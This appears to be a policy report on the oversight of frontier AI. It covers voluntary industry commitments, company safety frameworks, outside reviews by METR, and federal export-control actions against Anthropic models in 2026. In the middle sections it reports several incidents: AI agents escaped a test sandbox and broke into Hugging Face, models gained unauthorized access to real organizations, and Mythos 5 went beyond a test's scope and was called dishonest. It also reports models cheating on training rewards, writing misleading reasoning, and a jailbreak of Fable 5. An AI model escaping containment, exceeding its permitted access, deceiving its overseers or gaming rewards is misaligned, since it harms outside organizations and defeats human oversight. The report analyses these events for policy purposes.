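Delegation failed because the people who knew about the danger worked for the company, and the agency lacked the staff or the will to find out for itself. Frontier AI shares the first problem and probably the second. If Congress created a licensing agency with a budget close to CAISI's, the agency would soon have to rely on the developers' engineers. Evaluators embedded in the companies but not employed by them should have less divided loyalties.

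Boeing described MCAS as an addition to an existing system. An AI developer could similarly use the gap on updates in Executive Order 14409 by presenting a new model as a revision of an old one. After the crashes, Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had followed the regulations. An AI company could say the same about an audit under the September accord after an accident.

### How far the comparisons go

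The table sets the conditions in each industry beside those in frontier AI.

| | Few companies | Harm that outsiders can measure | Shared reputation or liability | Public authority that can punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat factories | No | Yes, by sampling air and water | Not a factor in the trials | Yes, including closure |
| Responsible Care | No | Yes, from a public register | Reputation | Yes for breaking the law, but not for breaking the code |
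| INPO | Yes | Partly; inspectors see bad practice, but accidents are rare | Both | Yes, including shutdown |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Yes | Hard to see before a crash | Not a major factor in the findings | Yes, but it relied on Boeing's staff |
| Frontier AI | Yes | Partly; tests exist, but no agreed danger level | Some shared reputation, no shared liability | Limited; states can penalize disclosure failures, and federal powers are case by case |

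None of these cases compares a regulated industry with an unregulated one. The pollution board regulated both groups of factories in each Gujarat trial. Chemical companies inside and outside Responsible Care had to obey federal environmental law, and the nuclear and aircraft industries had regulators throughout. The cases are therefore better evidence about how to design oversight than about whether an AI regulator would do more good than harm.

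The cases also differ in the strength of their evidence. The Gujarat trials can show cause and effect, but only for fairly small factories in one Indian state. King and Lenox had good data but no random assignment. People study INPO because it seemed to succeed and the 737 MAX because it failed so badly, while ordinary cases get less attention.

Another difference is that an AI developer may replace its main model several times in two years, while a textile plant's boiler stays much the same. But the government could run a smaller version of the Gujarat trial on AI auditors without waiting for better comparisons. It could assign auditors at random to some new models, let the companies choose their own auditors for the rest, and have a second team repeat part of the work in both groups. The sample would be small with six companies, but each releases several models, and a gap as wide as the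 one in Gujarat would show up quickly.

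## The record of safeguards set by AI companies

In July 2023, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary safety commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed on in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody cancelled these commitments, so there is a fairly long record of what companies do when no law requires them to act.

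The companies promised to have people attack their models to find dangers, to share what they learned with each other and with governments, and to protect unreleased model weights from theft. They also promised to reward outsiders who reported flaws, to help people recognize AI-made audio and images, and to publish what their models could and could not do. The last two commitments, on research into social risks and on using AI for problems such as climate change and cancer, were much vaguer. The companies said they would keep all eight until regulation on the same subjects took effect. The White House did not set up a system to check whether they did.

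### How the companies scored

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a program for detecting insider threats, and answered them for all 16 companies. Two researchers scored each answer separately. They agreed about three-quarters of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that the answer was yes.

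The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent (25 of 30 points), followed by Anthropic with 80 percent and Google with 77 percent. Apple scored lowest with 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety work, took the top six places and averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten companies.

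The companies scored lowest on securing model weights, averaging 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (Wang and colleagues also give an average of 22.9 percent in one passage, but that is too high to match the scores they report for individual companies.) A thief could run a stolen model without the developer's restrictions, which makes securing the weights one of the more important promises. But some of the 16 companies hardly develop models, and Meta, which scored zero, was giving away the weights of its main models at the time.

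Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they had shared non-public information with the government, through their testing agreements with the office that became CAISI. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps them market those models.

These scores measure published evidence rather than conduct. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish anything. A company with excellent security has a good reason to keep the details private, so a zero may mean only that it published nothing about them. The points that companies did earn can also mislead. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some child abuse material. Most companies got full marks for labeling AI-made audio and images, in many cases because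 they made no models that produce them.

The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did, since a company might have tested its models anyway. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first seven signatories scored higher than the next eight because the commitments already suited their business. They recommend that future agreements specify what would count as evidence of compliance and have companies publish a report on their compliance, for example after six months. The September accord requires an external auditor but no public report.

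Later scorecards also gave the companies low marks, though they measured other things and so don't show a trend. The Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 letter calling for a pause, graded seven companies in July 2025. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company got better than a D for its plans to keep much more capable AI under control. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic ranking of how much developers disclose, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Part of that drop may be due to new questions and new companies in the index.

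In 2026 a group called Guidelight AI Standards graded five companies on their published plans for containing a model that escapes, according to the design firm ZURB. OpenAI scored highest, with 3 points out of 5, mostly because it had paused work and described the steps it took. Anthropic and Meta scored lowest, and Meta showed no evidence of a plan. Legal caution may partly explain why companies disclose little. A lawyer told TechCrunch that if a company makes a very specific promise and breaks it, customers or regulators could call the promise deceptive marketing. This risk gives voluntary promises a little force, but it also encourages companies to promise less.

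### How a company's own safety framework works

Leading developers also have their own safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A typical framework names a dangerous ability, such as helping an untrained person make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for it. The company tests each new model, and if one reaches the threshold, the company has to add safeguards, such as tighter security for the model's weights, filters on what it will answer, or a limited release. The frameworks are meant to settle these decisions early, because it is harder to be strict once a valuable product is waiting for release.

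OpenAI applied its framework to a model called Astra in August 2026. It slowed the release because it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" threshold for cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that on 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the threshold and that it would soon release the model broadly anyway, at first limiting its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers.

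The framework delayed and restricted an important product while OpenAI was preparing to sell shares. But OpenAI alone decided whether Astra had reached the threshold, which restrictions would be enough, and when the delay should end. In the same month, Anthropic judged that it did not need to pause work on its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page risk report. Outsiders had little basis for judging which company was being more careful.

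Companies can also change their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists revised thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for AI that helps develop new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. A revision doesn't necessarily weaken a safeguard, because a test designed for an old model may be useless for a new one. Still, it is awkward that the company approaching a threshold also revises it.

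The third version of Anthropic's policy made a bigger change. It dropped the company's commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk, according to a list of criticisms by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility. Flexibility is useful in a field that changes this quickly, but the commitment to stop was the part of the policy most likely to cost Anthropic money, so it was the best test of whether a voluntary safeguard would hold. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) had linked weaker safeguards to competition among AI companies and between the United States and China.

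Calvin also objected that Anthropic had written a second, weaker document, its "frontier compliance framework", which set no binding rules on how the company uses models internally. Amodei defended this on the same ground. The penalties in SB 53 help explain the second document, because a company will keep its more ambitious promises out of the framework that California can enforce.

### Who decides that a threshold is met

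Anthropic's revised threshold for AI-accelerated research applies if AI is speeding up progress by a set amount, whether the company has observed the speed-up or only expects it. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met this threshold. It based the judgment on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and said it had not relied on what it had observed from current ones.

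Five days earlier, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe. But METR thought those models might plausibly have crossed the early-warning threshold already, and it said that Anthropic's August report had understated the speedup in research.

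If METR was right, the company recognized the crossing almost four months late. That delay is serious for a threshold meant as an early warning, because a developer can train a new model in that time. The timing suggests that METR's review pushed Anthropic toward its announcement, though Anthropic may have been about to make it anyway. It probably also mattered that the statement was in a securities filing. A company that misleads investors in such a filing can face lawsuits and penalties, so Anthropic had a legal reason to be accurate.

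Anthropic's unusual structure could make its decisions more independent. According to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company generally elects a majority of the board. The founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters, including the choice of the remaining directors. The trust gives outsiders more power than they have at Meta. However, the trustees' main power is to choose directors, so they could replace a board that keeps misjudging thresholds only after learning that it had done so.

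### What outside reviewers could check

METR had already examined a different part of the August report, on misalignment, which means that a model acts on goals its developer did not intend. Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. It based this on several claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities they conceal, that severe misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely, and that monitoring would probably limit much of the damage. Anthropic also listed weaknesses in the argument, including that its models may be able to tell when they are being tested more often than it believes. It included its own model Claude's review of the assessment as well.

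METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk. But in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Because of examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

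This is a poor result for self-regulation, even though the reviewers agreed that the risk was low. Limited ability is a safeguard that disappears as models improve, and they are improving quickly. A company with only its own report might well have taken "low risk" as a sign that its precautions were working.

The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was relatively lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. It did neither, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. But if a company did veto a review, the public might not learn that the review existed.

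For the November assessment, METR got much more access and a guaranteed right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, and Amodei's critics should share it if they want AI to slow down. But because of the redactions, readers have to trust METR's judgment on data they can't see, and METR acknowledged that much of that data had several plausible interpretations.

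### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents when they escaped an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) of 16 July that an autonomous AI system had gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no tampering with the models it hosts for the public.

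At that point Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know whose agents they were. On 21 July, OpenAI identified its own models as the source, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

It is less clear when OpenAI found out. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* reported that sources had told Reuters the company did not know its agents had attacked Hugging Face until Hugging Face published its post. This conflicts with OpenAI's own account.

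OpenAI's first post gave only a basic overview. Executives at other companies pressed for more, and Greg Brockman said that OpenAI was still investigating, according to Fortune (2026). More details followed a week after the first post, and OpenAI eventually disclosed in a technical report that agents had communicated with one another in unexpected ways in May and had caused an outage in early July. Such signs are easier to recognize afterward, but either could have prompted OpenAI to stop the tests before anyone outside the company was harmed.

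### The incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and on 30 July reported three incidents, involving six runs, in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. The models had been told to attack made-up targets in the tests. PBS reported that two of the three organizations said they had not noticed the access.

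Five days later the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, reported on its own tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) said that the company's model Mythos 5 had taken actions beyond the scope of the test, affecting real people and organizations, in 9 of 43 runs. The institute had deliberately connected the model to the internet, which was its normal practice at the time, and Anthropic's usual protections against hacking were off. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that the institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in all, two of them by an OpenAI model. Meta also disclosed an escape during internal testing.

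In September, Anthropic announced a fourth incident, which its first search had missed. Its staff found the missing records in August while collecting material to show METR.

| Incident | When it happened | Who found it | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July 2026 | Hugging Face | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| Anthropic models gain access to three organizations | From April 2026 | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | 30 July |
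| Mythos 5 goes beyond a British government test | July 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 4 August |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gains access to another system | January 2026 | Anthropic, while preparing records for METR | September |

Such behavior was rare in Anthropic's tests, occurring in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. More worryingly, Anthropic's routine monitoring caught none of its incidents when they happened, and the January one went unnoticed for about seven months. Every case in the table was discovered by an outside organization or through a search prompted by an outsider's action.

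Anthropic's explanation also changed. Calvin criticized a letter in which the company had told Congress that a misconfigured test environment explained the incidents better than misaligned goals did. The company later walked the letter back. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), dated 31 August, blamed both weaknesses in operational security and problems with the models' alignment. In October, Anthropic called Mythos 5's conduct in the British test a severe form of dishonesty. The company deserves some credit for correcting itself in public, but its first account, given to the people who might regulate it, was the one most favorable to Anthropic.

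### Evidence in the companies' favor

The same incidents provide some of the best evidence for voluntary safeguards. Two of the organizations Anthropic's models broke into did not know it had happened, so Anthropic could probably have avoided publicity. Anthropic told them and published the figures within nine days of OpenAI's disclosure. State AI laws define incidents narrowly and probably did not require this. OpenAI's disclosure is weaker evidence of goodwill, because Hugging Face had already gone public and called the police. Both companies paused some of their tests while they added monitoring, according to Fortune (2026).

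Anthropic also published embarrassing facts in its August report. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions, and that the company trained a model directly on misaligned behavior. A company that cared only about its image would have left these out. But readers can't tell what a company has left out, and such disclosures make an honest developer look worse than a silent one, which is a reason to require them from all developers.

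Outside access has grown too. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents inside their companies, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report*. The reviews have sometimes changed what a company publishes. In May, METR (2026) wrote that it had criticized the argument in Anthropic's February risk report and expected the company to revise the public version. No law required any of this, and it gave outsiders a better view of these companies than Wang and colleagues could get from published documents.

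Amodei answered Calvin by listing choices that he said had cost Anthropic a good deal commercially, including strict filters against biological weapons, a delay in releasing Mythos, support for SB 53, and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepted that the costs were substantial but thought that other considerations had left the company little choice in several cases. The filters are perhaps the strongest example, because they annoy paying customers every day and give Anthropic no obvious advantage over its rivals. The approach has limits, though, because someone blocked by Anthropic's filters can try another company's model.

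Withheld releases are harder to interpret. In August, Anthropic described an unreleased system called Model 2 that it had no plans to sell, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). That decision may not reflect caution, since the company said it routinely trains experimental versions it doesn't intend to release, and its staff used Model 2 heavily for coding and other work. Keeping a model from the public prevents criminals from misusing it but does little to stop the model from behaving badly on the company's own computers. The Hugging Face attack, for example, came from a test inside OpenAI.

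### What employees fear

By November, unreleased models had become an urgent concern inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. They said that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed those models could be released safely. In internal tests, the models had been difficult or impossible to control. One of them, a research version of Claude, had been used to solve the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years.

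The sources gave two technical reasons. First, developers train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating, which can include getting around safety restrictions. Second, developers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but the most advanced models write out less of it and sometimes give a misleading account. If this is right, two of the main tools behind the companies' safety frameworks are becoming less reliable as the need for them grows.

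More than two dozen sources is a lot for a story of this kind, but they are anonymous and not a random sample, and worried people have more reason to call a reporter. They also disagreed, with some thinking the problems could be fixed and others wanting the companies to stop training new models. A few people have spoken under their own names, including Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September and accused both companies of racing toward AI that improves itself. Fortune (2026) quoted the claim that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." Senior employees know more about the models and usually own more shares, so if the claim is accurate, their concern is hard to dismiss as ignorance or self-interest.

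Several of Mills's sources feared executives would put profit ahead of safety. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." But employees at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only and sell outsiders more limited products based on them. Trump's order ties government access to a planned release, so a developer with such a policy could argue that the federal review framework never applied to its most powerful models.

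## The record of federal review and intervention

The federal government reviewed or restricted several frontier models in the summer of 2026, before it had finished writing its procedure for doing so. It forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June and then asked OpenAI to limit the launch of one of its models. Both companies faced these demands even though they already had testing agreements with CAISI.

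CAISI extended its agreements to Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May. Its testers had no power to block a release, but the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) predicted that their reviews could affect how and when new models reached the public. Within weeks the government was influencing releases, though the pressure on Anthropic came from another part of the Commerce Department, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports.

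### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different restrictions, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work.

On the evening of Friday, 12 June, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received a letter at 5:21 p.m. telling it to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality that quickly, so it shut both models off for everyone. One user told Breaking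 Defense (2026) that the model was working at five o'clock and offline by eight.

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* described it as the first known use of US export controls against a specific frontier model. The firm advised businesses to check their software for automatic calls to the two models, because a sales tool or coding program might depend on Fable 5 without its users knowing.

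Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The concern came from Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, alerted officials to the flaw.

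### How serious the flaw was

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model the company tested could write the demonstration code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the claim is specific enough for a competitor to check. Spencer Fane also notes that more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Officials had given Anthropic only verbal evidence by the time it shut the models off.

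There is still a reasonable case for the government's caution. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 has the same abilities behind its safeguards, so a way around them is more worrying than it would be on a weaker model, even if the first output it produces is harmless. Officials could not know on 12 June whether the method would also work for more harmful requests. This case is stronger for a suspension of a few days for testing than for one of 18 days.

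Neither side had an agreed way to measure how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since proposed one, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a jailbreak on four questions:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many kinds of attack it works for;
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack;
- how easily other people could find it.

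If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon finding would score low on the first question and probably on the second. It might score higher on the third, since Anthropic said the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. A company shouldn't have the final word on a scale that measures its own failures, but even a rough scale would have given officials something to compare Fable 5 with. One person familiar with the dispute told Axios that a shared standard might have avoided the export controls (*Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*, 2026).

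### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which notifies a single company that it now needs a license for a certain kind of export. The department sends such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips or chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the breadth of this one unprecedented.

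Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examined the order's legal basis after Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. One provision the department cited concerns military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But the order barred all foreigners, whatever their nationality or occupation, and the department did not specify which military uses it meant. The other provision allows "interim controls" on emerging technology essential to national security. It suits a new and powerful AI model better, but it applies only to exports.

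The remaining question is what Anthropic exported. Under the regulations, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country, but only if the company "releases" the technology. Fable 5 users see the model's answers but never its weights or source code. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

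It is hard to see why distillation should make a chatbot's answers a release of technology, though the department could argue that enough answers give the technology away. In distillation, a foreign laboratory sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese laboratories do this. But engineers can also copy ordinary software, slowly and with difficulty, by working out its source code from the version that runs on a computer, and the regulations still exclude that version from the rule about foreigners in the United States.

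In May 2025, Trump's Commerce Department rescinded a Biden-era export rule that would have created a category for model weights, calling it a burden on innovation. The rule might not have covered ordinary use of a model either, but it would have been a better tool because it would have made the status of the weights much clearer.

Anthropic obeyed the order, called it a misunderstanding and negotiated. A customer, Legion Legaltech, sued on 23 June and argued that access to a model is not an export. The administration lifted the controls a week later, which probably left the court with little to decide. The order was at best a strained use of export law, and the government could still use the same legal theory in another dispute.

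### How the bar ended

On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organizations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that monitors conversations and blocks dangerous requests. The company says the classifier stops the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. This made the product somewhat less useful to programmers, and the gain in security was probably small if other models could already find the same flaws.

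Anthropic reported that CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI did think the old safeguards were that strong, its findings are hard to reconcile with the decision to withdraw the model. They may also explain why the government changed its mind. In that case CAISI was useful, but the government would have done better to consult it before sending the letter.

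According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick's letter recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for model releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. He set no criteria for doing so and did not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, along with staff and computing power to help with testing. Some of this should improve testing, but the company agreed to it while two of its main products were off the market.

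Lutnick then wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The word "approve" fits awkwardly with the administration's order of 2 June, which had disclaimed any licensing requirement for new models.

### OpenAI's limited launch and the executives' complaints

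On the day the government partly cleared Mythos 5, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch but changed it at the government's request. OpenAI released the model generally 13 days later, on 9 July. Altman then told CNBC that the process had been "very productive", though he had reason to speak well of it because OpenAI's next model will face the same officials.

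Constantin (2026), in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*, summarized a Politico report that executives at frontier AI companies considered the administration's ad hoc approach more damaging than anything Biden had proposed. Many in the industry had donated to Trump's campaign because he promised to leave AI alone.

PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) summarized the same report differently, attributing the comparison to Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser who might be expected to prefer Biden's policy. Khan called the new system "vibes-based" and said it had produced an almost complete moratorium on new releases. The moratorium claim was too strong, since GPT-5.6 was generally available less than two weeks later.

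The industry's wish for clear rules is better documented than the comparison with Biden. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group that represents some leading AI companies, told Politico there was a "real need for a formal process". A policy adviser to major developers said the companies were "walking on eggshells" because they feared that pressing the White House for answers might bring export controls on them too. If so, public complaints understate the companies' discontent, and any praise from those with models awaiting release would also understate it.

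A company might understandably agree with the comparison, whoever made it, because a reporting duty is easier to plan for than an evening letter that takes its main product away from customers. Industry and Republicans called Biden's reporting duty overreach, though it could not stop a release. Under Trump, Anthropic lost a product three days after its launch, over an unwritten standard.

### The unpublished framework

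The federal review framework, which the White House declared final on 3 August, should have replaced this improvisation. Officials presented it the next day to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that they did not let anyone scan or photograph the document, so the companies have to rely on memory. Industry had seen and marked up an earlier draft, but people at the meeting could still have left with different ideas of what the final version requires.

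Outsiders rely on accounts from anonymous people who attended the briefings or heard about them. A covered model must reportedly be state-of-the-art, pose a risk to national security, and be closed, meaning that its developer keeps the weights private. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August found no clear definition of "state-of-the-art", and a source told Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, that "national-security risk" was not clearly defined either.

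Nolan reports that, under the framework, companies should submit models when they are nearly ready for launch. Several officials share the review, and the model stays in a high-security environment where the reviewers log all access. Employees' access would also be limited, and Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If that is right, the framework goes further than the order, because it would briefly restrict a company's internal use of unreleased models, though only those it plans to release.

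The framework has no process for companies to report publicly on harm that a model causes before its release, Axios found, even though OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test only weeks earlier. It also excludes open models, which anyone can download. Companies that publish their weights benefit from avoiding review, but some told Nolan that customers might come to prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. The exclusion also leaves out the Chinese open models that worry Washington. A lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for them.

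Smaller developers were not present when the large companies heard the terms of review. Semafor reported concern in the industry that these developers might not volunteer because they don't know enough about what they would be agreeing to. A start-up with an unusually capable model might want the government's help to find its flaws, but it would have to hand over its most valuable asset on terms it had never read.

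Officials haven't publicly explained the secrecy, and the White House did not answer when Semafor asked for its reasons. There are good reasons to classify the benchmark and the threshold, but Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) noted that the order does not classify the framework itself. The White House could presumably publish the deadlines, the responsible officials, the treatment of company secrets and the procedure for disagreements without revealing any test questions. Administration officials told companies in August that they planned a public event to promote the framework, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that the framework was still unpublished in September.

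### Whether the system amounts to licensing

The fullest argument that the administration is in effect licensing AI models is *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. Conner concedes that no single step created a licensing regime. But he argues that the president, without authority from Congress, has taken control of the standards models must meet, who gets them early and when the public may have them. He says the treatment of Anthropic is an implicit threat to every other developer, so cooperation is voluntary "in name only".

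In Conner's hypothetical worst cases, the administration could secretly make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave the Democrats out, or hold back one company's model while clearing a rival's. He offers no evidence that it has done either, though the secrecy would make such evidence hard to find.

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published by Lawfare on 13 October, lists questions that remained ten weeks after the White House finished the framework, including which models it covers, who has access to the document, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A rule against such sharing could affect safety directly, because it would deprive American developers of some of their best testers. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, helped test Fable 5 before its launch.

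People on the right have made the same charge. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks warned Trump in May, before the order was final, that voluntary vetting would become de facto licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) repeated the charge on 26 June, the day of OpenAI's limited launch. Adam Thierer of the libertarian R Street Institute told Semafor that the result looked "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's approach. These critics disagree with Conner about how much regulation AI needs, which makes their agreement on this point more persuasive.

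The administration says the framework is voluntary, and some evidence supports this. Unlike Biden, Trump has not used the Defense Production Act against AI developers. The White House said in July that it neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision to release GPT-5.6. A developer can also avoid the framework by publishing its model's weights, which a licensing system would be unlikely to allow.

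The claim would be easier to believe if a developer had turned down a request and released its model without trouble. The known cases don't test that, because the companies cooperated or had no choice:

| Model | What the government did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Fable 5 | Barred foreign nationals on 12 June | Anthropic withdrew it, added a classifier and restored it on 1 July |
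| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | Barred foreign nationals on 12 June | Some American organizations regained access after 26 June |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | Asked for a limited launch on 26 June | General release on 9 July |
| Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber | Received access before release | Google announced the access on 21 July |

For 18 days in June, the government literally required Anthropic to have a license to serve foreign users. The GPT-5.6 case was closer to "de facto" licensing in the usual sense, since OpenAI complied with a request two weeks after seeing what happened to a competitor. "Licensing" fairly describes how the government treated those two companies that summer, but it is less certain that it describes the system since August. All four cases predate the finished framework, which *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) described as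 an apparent attempt to formalize them. The public would probably learn that a later review had delayed or changed a model only if the company or an official disclosed it.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how officials can use broad security powers against a company that disagrees with them. The Washington Examiner reported that Anthropic's Claude had been the only AI system permitted in classified military settings. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused any restrictions. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a designation that lets the government exclude a supplier on security grounds. According to Conner, OpenAI signed an agreement for classified work a day after the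 government acted against Anthropic.

The Pentagon was free to buy from someone else if it disliked the seller's terms, and elected governments have a good claim to decide how their armed forces use a lawful product. Calling the seller a security risk goes further, because it can damage the company's business with other customers and warns other suppliers not to ask for similar terms.

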